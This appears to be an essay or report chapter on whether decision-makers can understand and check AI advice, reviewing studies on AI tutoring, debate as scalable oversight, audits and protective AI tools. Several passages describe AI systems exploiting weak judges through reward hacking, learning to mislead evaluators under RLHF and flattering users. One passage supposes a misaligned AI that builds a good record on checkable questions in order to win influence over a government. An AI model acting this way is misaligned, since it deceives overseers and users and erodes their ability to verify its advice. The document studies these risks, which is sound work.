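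A powerful AI system may have learned useful things that nobody has asked it to explain. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero and teach it to people. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human.

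1. The researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity when it considered a good line of play with its activity when it considered a worse one. They looked for patterns that consistently separated the two, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.
2. They kept the concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, since people were less likely to know those already.
3. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on a few positions that illustrated each concept. They kept the concept only if the weaker program then chose better moves in other positions where it applied.
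4. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four players did better on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each had only 12 to 16 puzzles per stage, so the smallest gain amounts to about one extra correct answer. There was no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this type of puzzle.

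The experiment still offers a way to soften Christiano's dilemma, because people can try to learn what the AI knows before they decide. The third step, which uses a weaker AI as a test pupil, could be especially useful elsewhere because it lets experts spend their time only on ideas that seem teachable. But the grandmasters saw only moves, without explanations in words, and the study measured whether they could apply a concept, not whether they could explain it. They were also among the best chess players in the world, and an idea they can pick up from a few examples may be out of reach for everyone else.

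### Learning with AI at school and at work

Most people encounter AI as a tool that will do a task for them on request. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how such a tool affects learning among nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students practised mathematics with only their books and notes, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a "tutor" version of the chatbot, and then took an exam without any help. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints instead of answers.

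During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Many had asked it for the answers. The tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI, so the hints prevented the drop in scores but did not raise them.

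In Anthropic's study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found similar damage among adults. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding faults in code, the skill programmers need to notice an AI's mistakes.

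Other trials have had better results. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in a well-taught class and another at home with an AI tutor. The tutor led students one step at a time through solutions that teachers had written in advance. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi tested an AI tutor with 165 British secondary school pupils. Human tutors checked each message before sending it and approved about three-quarters with little or no change.

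| Trial | What the AI did | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Gave answers on request | Exam scores 17% below those of students without AI |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Gave hints based on correct solutions | About the same as students without AI |
| Shen and Tamkin | Wrote and explained code on request | 50% in a quiz, against 67% without AI |
| Kestin and colleagues | Led students through prepared solutions | About twice the learning gain of the class, in less time |
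| LearnLM and Eedi | Asked guiding questions, with a human checking | 66% solved the first problem on the next topic, against 61% with a human tutor alone |

The designs that harmed learning let people hand the thinking to the AI. The better ones made people take the next step themselves and usually had correct solutions to work from. This comparison is rough because the trials differed in subject, participants' ages and what the AI was compared with. The Harvard students took their test straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show how much they remembered later. The British trial is the most relevant to understanding because it used a problem from a new topic, but it was small and the advantage was modest.

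How people use a tool matters as well as its design. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked the AI about concepts, or had it explain the code it had written, scored 65 per cent or more. Those who left most of the work to it scored below 40 per cent. The groups were small and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Still, everyone had the same assistant, so a ministry could probably help its officials understand much more by changing how they use a system it already owns. For instance, it might require them to write their own assessment before they see the AI's.

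Officials with a deadline may ask AI for a briefing rather than hints that would help them learn, because working through hints takes longer. But even a good summary can leave its reader with little understanding. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) compared people who learned about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from an AI summary with people who learned from ordinary web links. Those who read the summary later wrote shorter and less original advice for others, even when both groups had seen the same facts. People seem to understand facts partly by finding and combining them themselves.

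### Illusions of understanding in science

People who lack understanding don't always know it. The Turkish students who did worse in the exam after using the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that scientists could make the same mistake. Scientists hope to use AI to read the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse data and judge papers. Messeri and Crockett think this could produce three illusions of understanding.

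- **Explanatory depth.** Scientists believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do, because they have a model that predicts it or a clear account that an AI wrote.
- **Exploratory breadth.** They believe they are considering every hypothesis worth testing, but they consider only those that AI tools can test.
- **Objectivity.** They believe that an AI has no point of view, although it has absorbed the views in its data and those of its developers.

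The first illusion gets its name from experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday objects such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain in detail how the objects work. After trying to explain, people rated their understanding lower. They seem to have mistaken familiarity with the objects for knowledge of how they work.

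Well-written AI explanations could make this mistake more common. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao warns that a proof can be "too slickly written", making routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Readers then pass over the difficult step without noticing that they have not understood it. A human author's uneven prose can show readers where the author struggled. Holtz's note avoids the problem by stating which step it leaves out.

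There is also some evidence that AI narrows research. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 million scientific papers and found that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that research using AI covered a nearly 5 per cent narrower range of topics. The difference is small, most of the papers predate today's language models, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in many ways. In mathematics, *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that separate AI proofs of the same statement were nearly twice as similar to each other in the results they cited as to human proofs. If AI systems tend to approach problems the same way, a scientist who consults five of them may get closer to one independent opinion than five.

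Messeri and Crockett base their warning on psychology and the history of science, and they did not measure how often scientists have these illusions. One can also reply that scientists have always relied on other people's knowledge. A biologist can use a microscope without being able to design its lenses. Eamon Duede, one of the two critics of the Riemann proof, argued more specifically in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that it does little harm if nobody knows how an AI arrived at an idea, as long as scientists then justify the idea by other means. Mathematicians, for example, have used a neural network to find which properties of knots might be related, and then proved the relationship themselves.

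This reply is strong when AI supplies ideas, but it covers fewer cases as AI also takes over justifying them. A researcher who asks one AI system for a hypothesis, has another test it and reads a summary by a third has little independent evidence. The illusion of explanatory depth is easy to detect, though. Rozenblit and Keil tested whether people understood things like zips by asking them to explain how they work, and the same method works equally well on a scientist or a minister, who only has to be asked to explain the matter without the AI's help.

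### Can decision-makers rely on AI as they rely on experts?

Ministers approve vaccines without understanding immunology, and it would be absurd to stop them. If an AI adviser is at least as reliable as human experts, requiring ministers to understand its advice before acting on it could lead to deaths. In 1854, the London authorities removed the handle of the pump that John Snow blamed for a cholera outbreak, although most medical experts rejected his theory of the disease. The authorities were right to act, and waiting until they understood how cholera spread would have been worse.

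But the answer applied only to that pump, while Snow's theory implied that any water supply containing sewage could spread cholera. In 1866 the disease killed more than 5,000 people in east London, where a company had supplied contaminated water. An AI adviser could have warned about both outbreaks, but for the second, somebody would have had to ask about the company's reservoirs, and people who don't understand the first answer are less likely to know what to ask next.

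Relying on human experts also differs from accepting an argument that nobody can follow. The minister doesn't understand the vaccine, but the immunologist does, and so do rivals who are eager to find the immunologist's mistakes. If no human can follow an AI's argument, human critics can't find the mistakes in its reasoning. Other AI systems might be able to do this instead, and people can check some claims without following the argument for them. Without such checks, people would learn that the AI was wrong only from the results.

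Experts who use AI may also lose the skills they would need if it failed or were unavailable. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find precancerous growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before it was introduced, but in only 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the fall. A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of skill if the AI finds enough extra growths and is nearly always available. The loss would be harder to accept if the doctors were also supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

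In Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, Christiano says he used to think that an AI system had to understand exactly what people want over the very long term. He now thought the system might only need to respect people's short-term preferences well enough that they stay informed and can correct its course. By this standard, the officials who approve the particle accelerator need to know what could go wrong, what the first sign would be, and how long they would have to shut it down, but they don't need to follow all the physics.

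That is much easier to learn, but it can still require some of the science. Without Molina and Rowland's explanation of how CFCs behave, nobody would have thought to watch the ozone layer for harm from refrigerators. So someone has to understand the mechanism well enough to choose what to monitor, even if the minister does not. A government could keep a small group of specialists for this and let everyone else rely on them. But it would have to train their successors, and beginners usually learn by doing the routine work that employers are quickest to give to AI.

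Relying on AI is more troubling when the advice is moral. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills imagines a woman, Eleanor, who wonders whether eating meat is wrong and takes a reliable friend's word that it is instead of thinking it through. Hills argues that even if the friend is right, Eleanor lacks something important, because she cannot give the reasons or act on them. Critics reply that it is better to do right on someone else's word than wrong by one's own reasoning, and that seems correct when a decision is urgent.

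A law has to last longer than one decision, though, and other people have to live under it. Suppose a parliament gives each family of copied minds a single vote because an AI recommended it. If the members cannot explain why, they cannot justify the rule to a copy that has lived apart for ten years and wants its own vote. They will also have to ask the AI again when two copies from different families merge into one mind.

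## Can people tell sound AI advice from unsound advice?

Members of parliament who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning may still be able to tell whether its answer is right. How well they can do this depends on the kind of answer.

An AI solution to an old puzzle in cryptography was unusually easy to check. Much of the internet's secure traffic relies on a US standard from 2000 that uses starting numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to hide a weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that one of the company's internal models found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model took less than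 half an hour and had no hints.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) describes checking this by writing his own version of the generator and starting it at the times the model had found. It produces the seed of a widely used curve as its 1,842nd candidate when started at 1:52 a.m. on 16 August 1997. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a random candidate has a 1 in 2^160 chance of matching a given seed. Trying 5,000 candidates for every second of a year would take only about 2^37 attempts, so the match cannot be luck. Valsorda did not have to trust the model or know how it had searched to check the result. He still can't explain why the NSA published only about half of the usable seeds.

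Checking an economic study is harder. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had an AI rerun the data and code behind 4,452 publications, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Rerunning the code can catch mistakes in calculation, but a result can reproduce perfectly and still be unjustified if the data are flawed or the method does not suit the question (Bishop 2026, *Trust in data*).

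Advice about the long-run effects of a policy is almost impossible to check. Suppose an AI system predicts that a law keeping children off social media until they are 16 will make them happier at 50. Lawmakers can't wait 35 years before deciding, and even after that long it would be hard to separate the effect of the law from the effects of everything else that had changed.

| Advice | How people can check it | What they cannot check |
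|---|---|---|
| Where the seeds came from | Run the generator again | Why the NSA skipped some seeds |
| When voter registration closes | Look at the election office's website | Almost nothing |
| Where a hurricane will go | Wait five days | Almost nothing |
| What an economic study found | Rerun its code | Whether the data and method suit the question, without expert judgement |
| What a social media ban will do | Compare countries after a few years | Effects in middle age |
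| Whether each copy of a mind should vote | Check the facts and look for contradictions | Most of the moral question |

People also leave many checkable answers unchecked. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, reports that Anthropic's model had flagged 23,019 possible software flaws and that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, about 8 per cent. Of 27 severity ratings, 13 were too high.

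### Letting two AI systems argue

"Scalable oversight" means methods that let people judge AI work they could not evaluate on their own. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each system tries to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose one system tells a minister that a chemical is safe and cites 400 studies. The minister can't read them all, but the opposing system can, and it might point out that in the most important study the comparison group had also been exposed to the chemical. The minister then only has to check that claim. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to defend, which may not be true when an argument has hundreds of steps and neither system can find the faulty one.

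*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers.

1. The judge said whether a claim was true or false, and how confident he or she was.
2. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In another 448, a single copy argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned to it, which was wrong about half the time.
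3. The judge answered again.

| Session | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Adviser right, judge began wrong | 0% | 74.7% |
| Adviser wrong, judge began right | 100% | 49.3% |

Judges had some ability to recognise good advice, since a correct adviser changed more minds than an incorrect one. But about half of those who began with the right answer abandoned it when a single AI argued against it. Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 for the single adviser (lower is better). The single adviser's score is worse than judges would have got by always saying 50 per cent.

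The comparison is hard on the single adviser, because most real advisers are right more than half the time. The counts for each type of session allow a fairer one. Judges ended up right in about 84 per cent of sessions with a correct adviser and 37 per cent of those with an incorrect one. If an adviser is right in a share *q* of cases, then:

*judges' accuracy = 0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)*

This equals debate's 70 per cent when *q* is about 0.7. If people responded to a better adviser in the same way, they would do better to listen to it alone when they know it is right much more than 70 per cent of the time. Debate is more useful when they don't know how reliable the adviser is, as is usual with advice they cannot check.

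*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported larger gains in an earlier experiment, which asked people about stories they had not read. Participants answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly without help, 78 per cent with a single AI adviser and 88 per cent after a debate between two AIs. But the debaters could quote verified passages from the stories, so participants gained evidence as well as arguments. AI judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was.

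### Newer results on debate

Experiments in 2026 gave more mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, though guessing would have scored 50 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be chance. When groups voted after a debate, with confident members' votes counting for more, accuracy reached 65.3 per cent.

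People are too slow to judge everything an AI system produces, so developers would like weaker AI models to act as judges too. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, possibly by chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a judge with a stronger model on coding and logic problems. A critic helped in three pairings, where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of merely summarising them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

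In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) first rewarded a model whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solutions to mathematics problems. The judge's approval kept rising, but after a while the share of correct solutions fell because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. For debate training, the researchers added a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 per cent and stayed near its peak for much longer. Without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer.

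*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 369 people, found that manipulative rhetoric moved human judges' verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

All these experiments used questions with known answers, which the researchers needed to score the judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports debates on subjective questions, for which the researchers could not calculate the judges' accuracy. Debate might still help on such questions by bringing out facts and objections, but nobody has measured whether it leads people to better answers.

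### When wrong answers become more convincing

Developers often train chatbots by rewarding answers that people approve of. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects people's ability to catch mistakes. They gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming problems. The researchers had not told the models to deceive anyone, but the training rewarded convincing wrong answers as much as right ones.

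Relying on users' approval can also reward sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In one experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better. So a company that relies on customers' ratings to find bad advice may encourage it.

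Political persuasion raises a similar problem. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make those claims less accurate. A reader might reasonably take many specific facts as a sign that an adviser has done the research, but in these conversations the messages with more facts were often less accurate.

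Persuasion can also lead people towards the truth, as when conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In a follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the AI's instructions to find out why. The effect disappeared when the AI had to persuade people without facts and evidence. This suggests that people were responding to the evidence, not just to a patient or fluent conversation partner.

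In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version gave similar results. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies more favourably than the one that argued against them. A second conversation that corrected the claims reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories.

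Together, these studies show that people respond to what looks like evidence but often can't tell whether it is genuine. An AI adviser's honesty therefore matters a great deal, because users will not reliably notice when the adviser is dishonest.

### Advice to voters

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a non-profit called Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI search tools and chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9 per cent of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9 per cent, the error could have misled someone into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

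Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four, and ChatGPT to one in ten. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, for example, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through an interface for programmers. The non-profit said it had compared that interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections and was still testing them.

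Another company, Forum AI, found at least one factual error in nearly 40 per cent of election answers from eight chatbots, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. The non-profit found a clear factual error in only 5.1 per cent of answers across all its questions, so the rate depends heavily on which questions researchers ask and what they count as an error. However, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, found that leading models rejected popular theories about rigged voting machines even when users kept insisting on them.

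A voter registration deadline is one of the easiest things to check, since the election office publishes it. But people ask a chatbot to save themselves the search, and they can't tell from the answer alone whether the date is right. Chatbots could help by linking to the official page or by refusing to give a date they had not just looked up.

Advice on which candidate to choose is harder to check because the choice depends on the voter's values. NPR's reporters posed as voters with different politics and asked five chatbots for recommendations. All five declined at first, but when the reporters said they were in a hurry, all except Google's Gemini listed candidates to match the voter's stated views. Such a list may be useful to someone who knows what they want. However, Rafael Batista, a researcher quoted in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), warns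 that a chatbot may select information that reinforces a voter's existing leanings, so that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

### Does a good track record carry over?

People could decide how far to trust AI advice they can't check by looking at how well the system does on questions they can check. Carl Shulman's plan for AI philosophy, for example, would select methods of reasoning by their success in mathematics, science and forecasting. Patients do something similar when they trust a surgeon who has done well with other patients. This approach works only if the record is long enough and whatever made the system right on the checked questions also makes it right on the ones they can't check.

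Length is the simpler requirement. If a system makes no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen questions, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate on questions of that kind is below roughly:

*3 ÷ n*

After an AI has given 300 correct answers in a row, its error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. That rate would be excellent for planning a bus route, but poor for deciding whether to release a genetic change that spreads by itself through wild mosquitoes.

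Even a perfect record is little evidence of how well an AI will answer questions that require a different ability. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that a Claude model had found the origin of the seeds, and in the same month about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated. The comparison is imperfect because an internal model solved the puzzle, and answering a question about a deadline requires current information more than reasoning. But if success doesn't carry over between two kinds of question that people can check, they should not assume that it carries over to a forecast for 2060. AI systems' good forecasting records are also little evidence about such a forecast, because they cover events a few months ahead.

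Training may teach the same model to be correct where developers can check its answers and merely convincing where they can't. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell. The researchers could tell that accuracy had fallen only because they had the correct answers, which they wouldn't have for a question about the distant future.

Misalignment would undermine the argument more thoroughly. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. If it sought influence over a government, it would have good reason to answer checkable questions accurately, because a good record would make officials trust it later. Adding more checkable questions would not expose it, since it could easily distinguish them from questions about 2060, whose answers nobody in 2026 can verify.

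Random audits would help with questions that experts can check only at great expense. Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 pieces of advice of which 20 are wrong, and experts thoroughly examine 150 chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one of the wrong ones is about:

*1 − 0.85^20 ≈ 96 per cent*

Because the system cannot predict which answers the experts will check, it has an incentive to be accurate on all of them. This safeguard covers only answers that the experts are able to check.

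Asking several AI systems takes less effort, but it works only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three systems are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only one question in 1,000. If they all learned the same false assumption from the same books, and it misleads them on 5 per cent of questions, they will be wrong together at least 50 times as often. On questions whose answers people can't check, nobody could tell that the systems agreed because they shared a false assumption.

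Carro and colleagues found some evidence that variety among AI judges helps. When seven different judges discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. When the seven were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, which could be chance. In these identical groups, judges in the minority often adopted the majority's view even when their own was right.

Researchers can partly test whether a method they trust on easy questions also works on harder ones. They can take hard questions whose answers they know, train and supervise a system as if they didn't know the answers, and then compare its advice with them. Kenton and colleagues did this for mathematics, and others could run similar tests in medicine or economics. Moral questions can't be tested this way because researchers have no answer key for them. Elasky and colleagues call the extension to areas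 without such checks a hypothesis that needs further work.

A ministry can also take less on trust by checking the parts of the advice separately. If an AI system recommends a social media ban, officials can look up its sources, rerun its calculations and ask it to predict how teenagers' sleep will change within a year. If sleep improves as predicted, the system's forecast for those teenagers' middle age becomes somewhat more credible, and if not, officials have reason to doubt it. Even if the prediction is right, they still have to decide how much weight to give teenagers' freedom.

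## Would AI's help arrive in time and change decisions?

Sound advice achieves nothing if it comes after the correction window has closed, or if the people in charge ignore it. Some people who expect very capable AI think the timing will take care of itself. They have in mind "superintelligence", AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. MacAskill and Moorhouse set out the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* before disputing it:

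1. Many of the hardest problems, such as what rights to give digital minds, will arise only after somebody builds superintelligence.
2. If that superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and people's plans for digital minds will no longer matter.
3. If it is aligned, people can ask it for solutions, which will be better than anything they could work out today.
4. Either way, alignment is the only problem people need to prepare for now.

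### Problems that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon search for new drugs much faster than chemists can, a large investment in searching by hand helps only until the AI arrives. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

Other problems will come before the AI that could solve them. For example, a group that already controls a government or an AI company might use AI systems of intermediate ability to seize complete power. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence might not help later, because it would be aligned with the people who had seized power.

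Some opportunities also close early. Countries are setting the first norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how many armed drones they build later. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The previous significant agreement had stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

A deal between rivals may be possible only while neither knows who will win. If the United States and China are both unsure which of them will build superintelligence first, each may prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share, even if its superintelligence could draft an excellent treaty.

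Finally, some preparations take years however clever the advisers are. Countries have to negotiate treaties, officials have to learn enough to understand the advice they receive, and the politicians in power at the crucial moment may have won office years earlier.

The argument for waiting is therefore convincing where AI will do the whole job and nobody needs the result sooner. It is much weaker where a solution needs the consent of people whose interests will change in the meantime. People can also act now so that a decision can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a time. The agreement would have to come first, so that people could use superintelligence to think about who should own those systems before anyone claimed them.

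### Building the useful tools first

If some problems will come before the AI that could help with them, one response is to develop that AI sooner. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose that people speed up three groups of tools. "Existential security" means safety from catastrophes that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

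| Purpose | Tools |
|---|---|
| Seeing problems clearly | Forecasting systems; fact-checkers, including ones that rate other AI systems for truthfulness; AI for moral philosophy |
| Acting together | Negotiation systems; systems that verify or enforce treaties; monitoring for dangerous weapons that protects people's privacy |
| Countering particular dangers | Automated research on AI safety; better information security; screening and early detection of pandemic viruses |

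Progress in general-purpose AI will make all of these easier to build, but developers can do several things to have them ready sooner:

- **Collect data and write tests.** A tool for avoiding bad decisions could learn from a collection of past mistakes. A good test lets developers measure each version automatically, so they can improve it quickly.
- **Build software around the model.** Such "scaffolding" might split a task into steps or connect the model to a database. The next model may make it obsolete, but by then it may have helped at a critical time.
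- **Secure computing power.** As AI does more of the research, the tools that companies and governments give computing power to will improve fastest.
- **Remove other obstacles.** Officials may need a simpler interface, stronger privacy protection or a supplier they trust before they will use a tool at all.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think extra effort might bring a tool forward by only weeks or months if companies can already see a large profit in it, but by many months, or even years, if few customers would pay for it. They do not expect to bring any important tool forward by decades.

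A few months could matter by changing the order in which technologies arrive. In a hypothetical case, AI might become able to design a pandemic virus in September, while a system that reliably spots suspicious DNA orders would not be ready until December, leaving the world exposed for three months. If the screening system arrived four months earlier, it would be running in August, before the danger began. But if it had been due three years after the danger began, arriving four months earlier would still leave the world exposed for 32 months.

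Anyone can start building a protective tool without permission, whereas delaying a dangerous one usually takes agreement among competitors. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider this a major advantage and think around 30 per cent of people who work on existential risks should already be focusing on such tools. But using a protective tool can still require agreement, as with a treaty-verification system, which is useless until countries have a treaty.

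Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes what some of these tools might be like to use. One would highlight sentences that are persuasive but misleading, another would warn people who were about to do something they might regret, and a third would track how reliable a speaker had been on a topic. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) also describes possible products that would let people get a forecast of superforecaster quality as easily as a search result, or ask for scenarios of where a decision might lead. Commercial forecasting systems that answer within minutes already come close to providing such forecasts, at least for events a few months ahead.

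### Could the same work increase the danger?

Work on protective tools might also speed up AI in general, leaving people less time to prepare. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that the size of this effect depends on how close a tool is to AI research. For example, a negotiation system might attract some investment to AI, but building it would draw talented people away from other AI work, so its overall effect on the pace is probably very small.

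The answer is less reassuring for automated safety research, because methods that automate one kind of research can help automate others. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would weigh the benefit of automating safety research earlier against the preparation people lose if powerful AI also comes earlier. That comparison is sensible, but they estimate neither quantity, so it doesn't settle whether the benefit is greater. The question matters because they think automating this research early enough could decide whether people keep control of AI.

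Some protective tools are also dangerous. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws, found one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, and worked out how an attacker could use it to run a fake bank website. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), the library now has a fix, and Anthropic has given the model only to selected partners because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Restricting access gives defenders a head start, but this helps only if they fix the flaws before attackers get a similar model.

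Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn about tools that help people act together. A small group could use them to hold on to power, and a government that could bind itself to carry out a threat might use that ability for extortion.

### An illustration with the CFC dates

The history of CFCs is a rough illustration, not a forecast, of what could happen if AI speeds up some steps but not others. Noticing and understanding the problem took about 40 years, from when manufacturers started using CFCs to Molina and Rowland's warning in 1974, which both raised the alarm and explained the mechanism. Agreeing on the Montreal Protocol took another 13 years.

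Suppose AI makes noticing and understanding ten times faster but leaves agreement as slow as before. The total delay becomes:

*40 ÷ 10 + 13 = 17 years*

The last row of the table assumes that technology also advances ten times as fast as it did then. It shows how much technology would change during each delay, in years of progress at the old pace.

| | What happened | Faster noticing and understanding | The same, with agreement twice as fast | Every step ten times faster |
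|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and understand | 40 years | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Agree and act | 13 years | 13 years | 6.5 years | 1.3 years |
| Total delay | 53 years | 17 years | 10.5 years | 5.3 years |
| Technological change during the delay | 53 years' worth | 170 years' worth | 105 years' worth | 53 years' worth |

AI would cut the delay by two-thirds, but more than three times as much new technology would still arrive before people had dealt with the problem. Reaching agreement would take up about three-quarters of the delay, up from a quarter. Just to keep up as well as people did in the twentieth century, governments would have to conclude the Montreal Protocol in about 16 months.

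The last row can make AI's help look less valuable than it is. Much of the damage from CFCs depended on how much people released, so 17 years of use would have done far less harm than 53. The 170 years' worth of technology still matters, because governments would have to deal with many other inventions during those 17 years, some of which might depend on the chemical they were trying to ban.

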